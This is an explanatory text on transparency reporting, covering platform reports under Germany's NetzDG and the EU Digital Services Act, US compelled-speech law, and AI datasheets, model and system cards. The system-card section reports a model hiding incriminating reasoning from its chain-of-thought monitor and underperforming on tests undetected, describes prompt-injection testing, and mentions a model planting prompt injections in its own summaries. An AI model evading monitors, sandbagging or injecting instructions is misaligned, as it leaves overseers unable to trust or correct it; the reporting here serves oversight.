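A platform transparency report is a periodic report by an online service on the content it removes and the complaints and government requests it receives. Technology companies published these reports voluntarily for years before any law required them, much as AI developers later did with model cards. The European Union now requires the reports and prescribes their format. In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech limits what a state can order a platform to report.

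### The voluntary years

Google began publishing transparency reports in 2010, with figures on more than 1,200 government requests from 36 jurisdictions to remove content or hand over information. Many companies followed after Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance practices in 2013. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of six companies with such reports in 2012 and more than 60 in 2015. The online marketplace Etsy was the first to add figures on how it enforced its own rules against users.

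Each company chose what to count and how, so readers could seldom compare two reports. Few companies gave outsiders enough access to check the numbers. Companies could also stop reporting. Bommasani and colleagues describe a steep decline in new voluntary reporting after 2021, and X, formerly Twitter, had stopped updating its transparency site by early 2024.

### Germany's law and the fine on Facebook

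Germany made reports compulsory with its Network Enforcement Act of 2017, known as NetzDG. The law required social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts, generally within 24 hours of a complaint. A network that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months. The maximum fine was €50 million.

For the first half of 2018, Facebook reported complaints about 1,704 pieces of content, while YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000 complaints. Facebook users could complain through the ordinary reporting button beside each post or through a separate NetzDG form that was hard to find, but Facebook counted only the complaints made on the form. In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million for giving the public a distorted picture. Facebook replied that the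 law was unclear.

The case shows how a company can reduce the number of complaints it reports through the design of its complaint form. A phone company has less room to do this with an outage, because the FCC's reporting threshold is based on how many people are potentially affected, whether or not they complain. Germany repealed most of NetzDG in May 2024, after the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) replaced it.

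### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to other online services since February 2024. Services take on additional duties depending on their type and size (Council of the EU, 2022).

| Service | Example | Main disclosure duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any intermediary | An internet provider | A yearly report on content moderation, government orders and complaints |
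| Hosting service | A web host | Also figures on notices of illegal content, and an explanation to each user whose content it restricts |
| Online platform | A small social network | Also figures on disputes and suspensions, user numbers every six months, and a copy of each explanation for a public database |
| Very large platform or search engine, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Facebook | Also reports every six months, a yearly risk assessment and audit, a public archive of advertisements, and data for researchers |

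Micro and small businesses are exempt from most of these reporting duties unless they run a very large platform.

If Instagram hides a photograph, it must send the person who posted it a statement of reasons. The statement must cover what Instagram has restricted, which law or rule the photograph broke, whether software detected the photograph or made the decision, and how to appeal. Instagram also sends the statement, without personal data, to a database that the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened in September 2023. Anyone can search or download the database, but it does not contain the photograph, so a reader cannot judge whether the decision was right.

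Very large platforms must also assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health and children. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must keep the supporting documents for three years.

An independent auditor then checks whether the platform has complied with the DSA. The platform pays for the audit, as a listed company pays for its own, but the auditor's fee must not depend on the result, and the same firm cannot audit the platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the platform has one month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it will not. The platform must publish the audit report and the risk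 assessment within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential passages from the public versions, but regulators get the full text.

Nineteen services had to undergo an audit in the first year and six more in the second, according to the audit firm KPMG. It found that the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX had still not published an audit report by December 2025. The first audit report published by X (2024) omits any obligation for which the auditor had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. The DSA allows such gaps if the auditor explains them, but a reader who sees only the conclusions could assume that X complied with the omitted obligations. The DSA also does not create a specialised body to inspect the auditors, whereas American law does so for the auditors of public companies.

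Researchers independent of commercial interests, including staff of non-profit groups, can ask for data already visible on the platform, such as public posts. Researchers at a university or similar institution can also apply to a national regulator for internal data, but must disclose who funds the work and promise to publish the results free of charge. A platform can object that access would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it has to propose an alternative. This access goes well beyond what researchers get under the American rules on food labels, company accounts and broadband, which is mostly what the company publishes.

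The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover for breaking the rules, and up to 1% for giving misleading answers to an investigation. If the company does not comply, the Commission can add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a yearly turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine would be €6 billion, plus up to €13.7 million for each day of delay.

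### The common template

The first DSA reports contained facts that companies had not disclosed voluntarily. X reported more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English, but at most two each for Bulgarian, Croatian, Dutch, Italian, Latvian and Polish. Companies used different file formats, categories and reporting periods, which made comparing the reports slow.

In November 2024 the European Commission adopted a common machine-readable template in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). Very large platforms now report on January to June by the end of August, and on July to December by the end of February. The reports break down the figures by type of content, country and month, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. The first reports using the template appeared in February 2026. According to the European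 Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), readers can now compare how many decisions different platforms made about scams or the protection of minors. They can also compare each report with the database, because both use the same categories.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, made that second comparison for eight social networks. They collected all 630 million statements of reasons that the networks sent to the database in the second half of 2025 and compared them with the networks' own reports for the same months. The two totals should be about equal for decisions that a network took on its own initiative under its own rules.

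| Network | Decisions in the database (millions) | Decisions in its report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

YouTube's report lists about 176 times as many decisions as YouTube submitted to the database. Snapchat has the opposite error. It sent the database 1.76 million decisions that began with a user's notice of illegal content, but its report lists 2,961.

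The networks' accounts of automation were also inconsistent. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, yet marked none of their statements as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) noted this mismatch before the common template existed. X marked nearly all of its statements as human work, although it typically acted on the day the content appeared.

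Some figures look implausible. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. User numbers have legal consequences because they determine which services count as very large. Several networks also submitted statements late. The DSA requires them to do so "without undue delay", but the median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X, while LinkedIn had almost none.

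Trujillo and colleagues could not tell which of two conflicting totals was right, or detect decisions that a network left out of both. Some gaps may come from different ways of counting. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the database's categories with platforms' terms and conditions and concluded that companies may fall back on catch-all labels partly because the categories overlap and fit some services badly. The Commission could fix the categories by rewriting their definitions. It could also use software to reject files that give country codes where the template requires languages, a mistake that several networks made.

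Still, the template made these errors visible. Before 2026, a researcher would have had to compare the totals by hand, and with voluntary reports would have had no second source to compare them with.

### Why the number of removals says little

Even an accurate count of removed posts would not show whether a platform is safe. Suppose users upload 1.25 million harmful posts in the first half of a year and the platform removes 1 million of them. In the second half, users upload 10 million and the platform removes 2 million. Removals have doubled, but the share of harmful posts removed has fallen from 80% to 20%, and 8 million remain instead of 250,000. A fall in removals is also ambiguous, because users may have behaved better or the platform may have stopped looking for harmful posts.

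Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. In the table above, Pinterest reported about six times as many decisions as YouTube, although YouTube has more than five times as many users in the EU. This difference does not show that Pinterest is more dangerous.

Removal counts, like adverse event reports, lack a denominator, which here is the amount of prohibited content that users see. A platform can estimate it by having reviewers judge a random sample of what users see. Facebook used this method to estimate that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views of content in the third quarter of 2020 included hate speech. Such an estimate is more informative than a count of removals, but it depends on the company's definition of hate speech, and outsiders cannot check it without the sample. The DSA's list of required figures does not include such an estimate.

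The DSA requires indicators of how accurate automated moderation is, and the template lists three. Accuracy is the share of all judgements that were correct. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught. Accuracy is nearly useless when few posts break the rules. If 10,000 posts in a million do, a system that flags nothing is 99% accurate and has a recall of zero.

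YouTube's figures for user content come close to this extreme, with an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15%. Taken literally, that recall means the software would miss 9,985 of those 10,000 posts. YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements, so it may have calculated recall differently for the two. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%. These cannot both be exactly true, but the accuracy could have been rounded up to 100% if violations are rare enough. An AI developer could mislead readers in the same way by reporting how many dangerous requests its model refused without estimating how many it answered.

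### The fine on X and what followed

The Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the Commission had opened proceedings two years earlier and based the amount on the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches. X had sold the blue tick that once marked verified accounts, which could mislead users about which accounts were genuine. Its archive of advertisements was incomplete and unreliable, and *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) notes that these faults kept outsiders from examining potential threats. X had also obstructed researchers who wanted its public data.

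Two of the three breaches concerned access for outsiders. None concerned the accuracy of X's statistics, although X had not sent the database any records of decisions made under its own rules. At the same time, the Commission closed a case against TikTok without a fine after TikTok made binding commitments about its advertising archive.

In July 2026 the EU accepted the remedies that X had proposed (Satellifacts, *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*, 2026), but X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. On 24 September the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X in that case. A Commission spokesperson called it the EU's "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). Objections from a foreign government can make the next such fine politically harder to impose,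 a problem that a food regulator does not have when it fines a local cannery.

The Commission has also begun to use companies' disclosures as evidence. On 3 December 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual risk assessments, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still reply before the Commission makes a final decision. A regulator could compare the assessments from year to year, even though few ordinary users are likely to have read them.

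### The American limit on compelled disclosure

An American version of the DSA would face a constitutional obstacle. The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people and companies to speak, as well as its power to silence them. Nutrition labels and annual accounts are also compelled speech, so courts need a way to distinguish them from, for example, a compulsory political slogan.

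The Supreme Court set a lenient test for mandatory disclosure in advertising in Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Ohio, advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device. He promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court allowed Ohio to discipline him for the omission. Under the test, a state may require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The test is lenient because an advertiser has little legitimate interest in withholding such facts.

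Lower courts have since applied Zauderer to disclosure requirements with purposes other than preventing deception. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington used it to uphold a rule requiring meat labels to state the country where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The same court later struck down a requirement that some companies describe their products as not found to be "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of Congo. Country of origin is a plain fact, but the judges thought the "conflict free" requirement made companies admit moral responsibility for a war.

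NIFLA v. Becerra (2018) narrowed the lenient Zauderer test. California had ordered licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that Zauderer did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services and abortion was a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed clinics to state in their advertisements that they were unlicensed. That requirement failed even the lenient test, because the state had shown no real need for it and a two-word billboard might have had to carry 29 words of official text in up to 13 languages. The majority said it did not question long-accepted health warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

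### X Corp. v. Bonta

In 2022 California ordered large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. The companies had to state whether and how their rules defined hate speech, extremism, misinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and how many posts they had acted against in each category. X sued. A trial judge treated the reports as factual and applied Zauderer. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision in September 2024.

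The appeals court reasoned that the reports were not commercial speech because they did not propose a sale, and that they made companies reveal their opinions on contested questions, such as whether a kind of political statement is hateful. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, and found that the provisions would probably fail it. The court suggested that a narrower law might require companies to disclose whether they moderate certain categories of content without making them define each one. In a February 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions, but companies must still publish their terms of service.

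The Ninth Circuit had ruled similarly a few weeks earlier in NetChoice v. Bonta, a case about California's requirement that online businesses report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. The court objected that companies would have to give an opinion about what is harmful. The DSA's risk assessments, on which the Commission's case against Meta partly rests, would face the same objection in California.

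The test therefore depends on the kind of speech the law compels. If the speech is not commercial, the government must usually show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If it is commercial and consists of uncontroversial facts about the company's own products or services, Zauderer applies. Other compelled commercial speech generally falls under an intermediate test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest without demanding more than necessary. Courts still disagree about which test applies to platform reports. Laws in Florida and Texas require platforms to explain each post they remove, and in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) the Supreme Court indicated that judges should ask whether these requirements unduly burden expression. The burden could be considerable, since eight networks sent the EU's database 630 million such explanations in six months.

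### How strict should the test be?

Supporters of a strict test fear that officials will use reports to influence what platforms publish. A company that must tell an attorney general how little "misinformation" it removed may remove more lawful speech to avoid an investigation. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argues in *The Constitutionality of Mandating Editorial Transparency* (2022) that regulators who demand such information can second-guess editorial decisions, as they could if they demanded a newspaper's reasons for rejecting letters. A state also frames the debate when it chooses the categories for the reports, such as "extremism".

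Opponents of a strict test reply that it could endanger many ordinary disclosure laws. Listed companies must judge whether a lawsuit is material, and drug companies must judge whether a reaction is serious. In his dissent in NIFLA, Justice Stephen Breyer warned that the majority's reasoning could put much of securities and consumer law in doubt. Robert Post of Yale Law School argues in *Compelled Commercial Speech* (2015) that the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly for the information it gives the public, so a duty to provide more facts usually serves that purpose. The years of voluntary reporting also suggest that, without a duty, companies report what suits them and stop when they like.

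The fear of official pressure is most convincing when a state sets contested categories and collects the results itself, as California did. It is much less convincing for figures that involve no opinion, such as the counts of government requests that Google published in 2010. Public audits and fixed definitions would also give officials less room to punish a company for its views. The distinction also matters for AI, because xAI has challenged California's law on AI training data as compelled speech. A duty to report the number of computing operations used to train a model would fit Zauderer more easily than a duty to give an opinion on the model's dangers.

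## Datasheets, model cards and system cards

AI developers' voluntary reports grew out of two 2018 research proposals, one for documenting data and one for documenting models. Both drew on practices in older industries that routinely test their products. Developers still decide most of what their documents contain, even where laws now require parts of this reporting.

### Datasheets

In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for the data used to train and test AI models, because they worried that models would reproduce biases in that data. Earlier research had found that commercial programs for guessing gender from photographs were almost perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong for as many as 33% of darker-skinned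 women.

Their datasheet has seven groups of questions, which roughly follow the life of a dataset.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Who paid for the dataset? |
| Composition | Can a reader identify individual people from it? |
| Collection | Did those people consent? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the creators keep the raw data? |
| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use it? |
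| Distribution | Do copyright or export rules restrict it? |
| Maintenance | Who will correct errors? |

Gebru and colleagues tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in their own section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations. They asked for facts instead, such as whether people had consented, so that respondents did not have to make legal judgements.

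The comparison with electronics is incomplete because datasets had no equivalent of the standards that electronics datasheets complement. An international body with close to 20,000 participating experts sets those standards, which cover how manufacturers make and test components. Gebru and colleagues also did not intend a datasheet to prove what a dataset contains.

### Model cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu, Gebru and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany each released model. Above all, they called on developers to break down test results by group, because an average can hide a serious fault. If a program is wrong for 2% of 900 younger people and 12% of 100 older people, its overall error rate is only 3%.

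"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also calls for results for combinations of groups, and illustrates the reason with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges concluded that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired both women and Black people. But the women it hired were white and worked as secretaries, while the Black people it hired were men and worked in the factory.

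The researchers wrote a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. It follows the nine sections they proposed.

| Section | What the smile detector's card contains |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 1, by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018; a neural network that first learned to recognise faces |
| Intended use | Adding cartoon smiles, describing pictures to blind people, finding smiling photos; not for detecting emotions |
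| Factors | Gender, age, race, skin type, camera and lighting could all affect the results; the tests cover gender and age |
| Metrics | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | The test portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Charts of the error rates by gender and age |
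| Ethical considerations | The people pictured are public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | No results by race or skin type; only two genders |

The four error rates measure different things. Suppose 400 of 1,000 photographs show a smile, and the program finds 360 of them but also labels 48 unsmiling faces as smiling.

- It misses 40 of the 400 smiles, a false negative rate of 10%.
- It mislabels 48 of the 600 unsmiling faces, a false positive rate of 8%.
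- Of the 408 faces it labels as smiling, 48 are not, a false discovery rate of 11.8%.
- Of the 592 faces it labels as unsmiling, 40 are in fact smiling, a false omission rate of 6.8%.

The real program's false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, so its "smiling" label is less reliable for them. Its false negative rate was higher for men as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the program might not suit a diverse audience. Because CelebA is public, an outsider with a copy of the program could repeat the tests.

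*Model Cards for Model Reporting* says that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". It describes cards as unlikely to be standardised enough in the near term to prevent misleading results, and recommends outside audits as well.

### What developers fill in

Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, encourages developers to attach a card to each one. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found cards for 32,111 of 74,970 models on the site as of October 2022, or 43%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, but the average card was only 191 words long.

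The researchers used software to look for keywords that marked each section.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built a model and left out how well it worked or where it failed. The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling. About 85% of the few environmental sections matched text that model-building tools insert automatically. Gebru and colleagues had opposed automating datasheets because they wanted the questions to make people reflect on their work. But for a plain measurement such as carbon emissions, automation seems to produce disclosures that developers would otherwise skip.

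Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card attracts users. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each card and averaging nearly 600 words. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards appeared, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models. In the second batch, of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.6% to 47.5%, and the comparison models showed no significant change.

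The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But the second batch received its cards only a week later, so its three weeks included the holiday too. The experiment therefore gives weak evidence that cards increase downloads. It did not measure whether people who read a card chose a more suitable model or used it more safely.

Later research has found similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 20% discussed how to interpret the model's workings. Its much higher figure for evaluation does not show that practice has improved since 2022, because the two studies used different samples and definitions.

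*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a separate safety card for models that anyone can download. On this card, the developer would report how it trained the model to behave safely, whether another AI model supplied the feedback, and how much of that feedback people checked. Someone adapting the model could use this information to judge whether it might have inherited the other model's blind spots.

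### From model cards to system cards

Four error rates could describe the smile detector fairly well because it had one task, but a chatbot has no single task, and its behaviour also depends on filters, search tools and standing instructions that the company adds around the model. Meta published "system cards" in 2022 to explain how Instagram ranks posts, and OpenAI used the term that year for a report on the risks of its image generator DALL·E 2. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, in March 2023, made the system card a familiar part of a major release. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) places system cards in a line of documents that also includes model cards, data cards and IBM's FactSheets.

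Companies do not use the terms consistently. The introduction to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) calls it "this model card". Google DeepMind publishes full safety results in separate reports and summarises them in its model cards. Its card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists a few general limitations, such as hallucinations, and refers readers to the previous model's card for more. By contrast, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long.

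Most system cards cover little beyond the model, despite their name, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025). They tend to omit how the company controls access, isolates the model from other systems, keeps logs and limits use. A business that wants to connect a model to its customer records may need those facts more than additional test scores.

### A system card from 2026

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. The company disclosed in the card that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's own safety framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

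OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the company monitors for signs of misconduct. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected. If OpenAI had wanted the card only as an advertisement, it would probably have left out these unflattering findings.

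OpenAI chose most of the tests and ran them itself. One measured resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, so the share that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to one in 476. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist prompt injection, so a model may do better against it than against a new attacker. OpenAI also tested Astra with an outside company, Gray Swan.

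Another set of tests used conversations based on real use that OpenAI chose because its existing models did not handle them well. The scores can show improvement on hard cases, but OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so readers cannot use them to estimate how many harmful answers Astra gives in a day.

OpenAI also decides when to stop using a test. It dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models score too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. This is sensible, but each change makes it harder to follow progress from one card to the next. OpenAI advises against directly comparing most scores from older cards with the new ones.

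The section on data and training is only three paragraphs long. OpenAI writes that it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The section names no source and gives no figure for the amount of data or computing power, so it would leave most of a datasheet's questions unanswered.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is similarly brief about training data. It mentions public data, internally generated data and other data the company has rights to, with a footnote on workflow data from the coding tool Cursor. SpaceXAI states that the card's main purpose is to show where the model is most useful, and many of the tests compare Grok with its rivals.

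Those comparisons depend on how SpaceXAI scored refusals. In a test of exploiting known software flaws, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 refused every task, and SpaceXAI recorded its score as 0.0%. In an internal test of AI research tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused two of 29 tasks, and SpaceXAI left those two out of the calculation. Both choices are defensible and disclosed in footnotes, but someone who looked only at the charts could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

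Comparing companies through their own cards is harder still. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that developers often run different tests and, even when they report the same one, may use different versions, tools or settings.

Developers have corrected cards after publication. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publication because it had configured the test wrongly. The change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists corrections made two days after release, including to figures that had the wrong model's name. Change logs are useful, but outsiders cannot tell how many errors went unnoticed.

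### Releases without a card

Companies have released several major models before publishing their model cards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, less than a year after promising at an international summit in Seoul to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April and promised a more detailed technical report.

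OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model", according to AllSides (2025). There is a case for requiring less paperwork for less capable models, but OpenAI itself decided which models were exempt.

xAI, which had made the same promises in Seoul, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests. It did not respond when reporters asked whether a card existed, as Fortune (2025) reported. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. A year later the delay was shorter. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) reported the launch on 8 July, six days before the date on the card.

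A company can also publish a card that covers only one version of a model. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking with a system card and GPT-5.4 Pro without one. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous tasks, including biological research and running cyberattacks. In the card for GPT-5, OpenAI described that generation's Pro version as the same model with a setting that uses parallel computing when it answers. This is a reason to expect GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro to behave similarly, but extra computing can help a model solve harder problems, so tests of Thinking may understate what Pro can do.

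### The seven questions applied to voluntary cards

| Question | Model and system cards as voluntary practice |
|---|---|
| Whom does the rule bind? | Nobody, though some companies have made public promises |
| What must they disclose? | Nothing in particular; the nine sections of 2018 were a suggestion |
| To whom? | Usually the public, on the company's website or the model's download page |
| When? | Usually at launch, but sometimes days or weeks later |
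| Who checks? | The developer, and outside testers if it invites them |
| What is the penalty? | None for publishing nothing; possible liability for a false statement |
| Who uses the information? | Programmers choosing a model, researchers, journalists and rival developers |

A card published at launch cannot include problems that appear later. Unlike drug companies, AI developers have mostly been free to decide whether to report such problems. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misbehaviour soon after its staff observe it, even if they cannot yet explain or fix it. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes the six cases OpenAI released with the framework. In one, an unreleased model wrote summaries of its work so that it could continue long tasks later. In 27 instances during training, it put what amounted to prompt injections for itself into the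 summaries.

### When a voluntary statement is false

American law already forbids companies to deceive consumers, even in documents they publish voluntarily. Under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive, and a misleading omission can also break the law. If a developer reported that attackers get past its safeguards less than 1% of the time, while knowing of a new method that works half the time, the figure could be deceptive even if it was accurate for the attacks tested.

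The FTC has already applied this law to claims about AI accuracy. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. In 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends breaking results down by group, which would have tested that claim.

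States have similar laws. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its medical summaries contained fewer than one severe error per 100,000. The company agreed to explain how it defined and calculated such figures if it used them in marketing. These three cases concerned marketing, but the same reasoning could apply to an error rate in a system card, especially if the developer repeated it in advertisements.

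The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception under section 5. Instead it obtains an order forbidding further deception, and each violation of the order can then cost the company more than $50,000. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges of violating it.

Many statements in a card would be hard to challenge. Courts tend to treat a phrase such as "our most aligned model" as boasting, whereas a resistance rate of 99.79% is specific enough to prove wrong. The FTC can demand a company's internal records, but it first needs a reason to suspect a problem. To count as deceptive, a statement must also matter to consumers. Few people choose a chatbot based on whether its developer can monitor its reasoning, so a false claim about monitoring might not qualify, even if it was important to public safety. The materiality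 test in securities law leaves a similar gap.

A customer could also sue for breach of contract. In American sales law, a factual claim about a product can become a warranty if it forms part of the bargain, although courts disagree about whether that law covers online software. Under their standard terms, AI companies usually supply the service "as is", limit damages and exclude promises made elsewhere. Under the Grok 4.5 card, use of the model is subject to SpaceXAI's terms of service and acceptable use policy. A large customer with bargaining power could insist that its contract include particular test results, but an ordinary subscriber could not. A customer who can prove deliberate fraud may be able to sue despite the standard terms.

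All these rules make it legally safer to publish less. Gebru and colleagues warned in 2018 that the information in a datasheet could expose its creator to legal risk, and a company that releases no test results cannot be sued for misstating them. Promises about future conduct also carry legal risk. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reports that xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and soon broke it by releasing the coding model Grok Code Fast 1. Under consumer law alone, xAI could have avoided that risk by publishing no policy, but California's frontier AI law now requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it.

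## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Developers choose what goes into their model cards, so outsiders who want to compare companies need to ask them all the same questions. Since 2023 researchers at Stanford and other American universities have done this in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies from 0 to 100 for how much they disclose. A high score doesn't mean a company's models are safe or good. With the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researchers hoped to persuade developers to disclose more and to track whether the industry was becoming more or less open.

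### How a company earns a point

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In 2025, 34 indicators covered what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 covered the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release. The remaining 36 covered what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what earns the point, and a sample answer.

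*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies are scored. Companies that agree to take part get four weeks to answer the questions for their flagship model. If an important company declines, the researchers compile a report from what it has already published. Two researchers score each answer independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 answers and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then has a week to respond to its scores and correct or add to its answers. In 2025 these responses raised the average score by 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

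| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who wrote the reports | The researchers | The developers | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

### Three indicators in practice

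One indicator covers how the developer gets its training data. The notes list methods such as downloading public datasets, crawling the web, licensing data, using customers' data, paying people to create data and generating it with other models. IBM named four methods and received the point, according to the *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the index.

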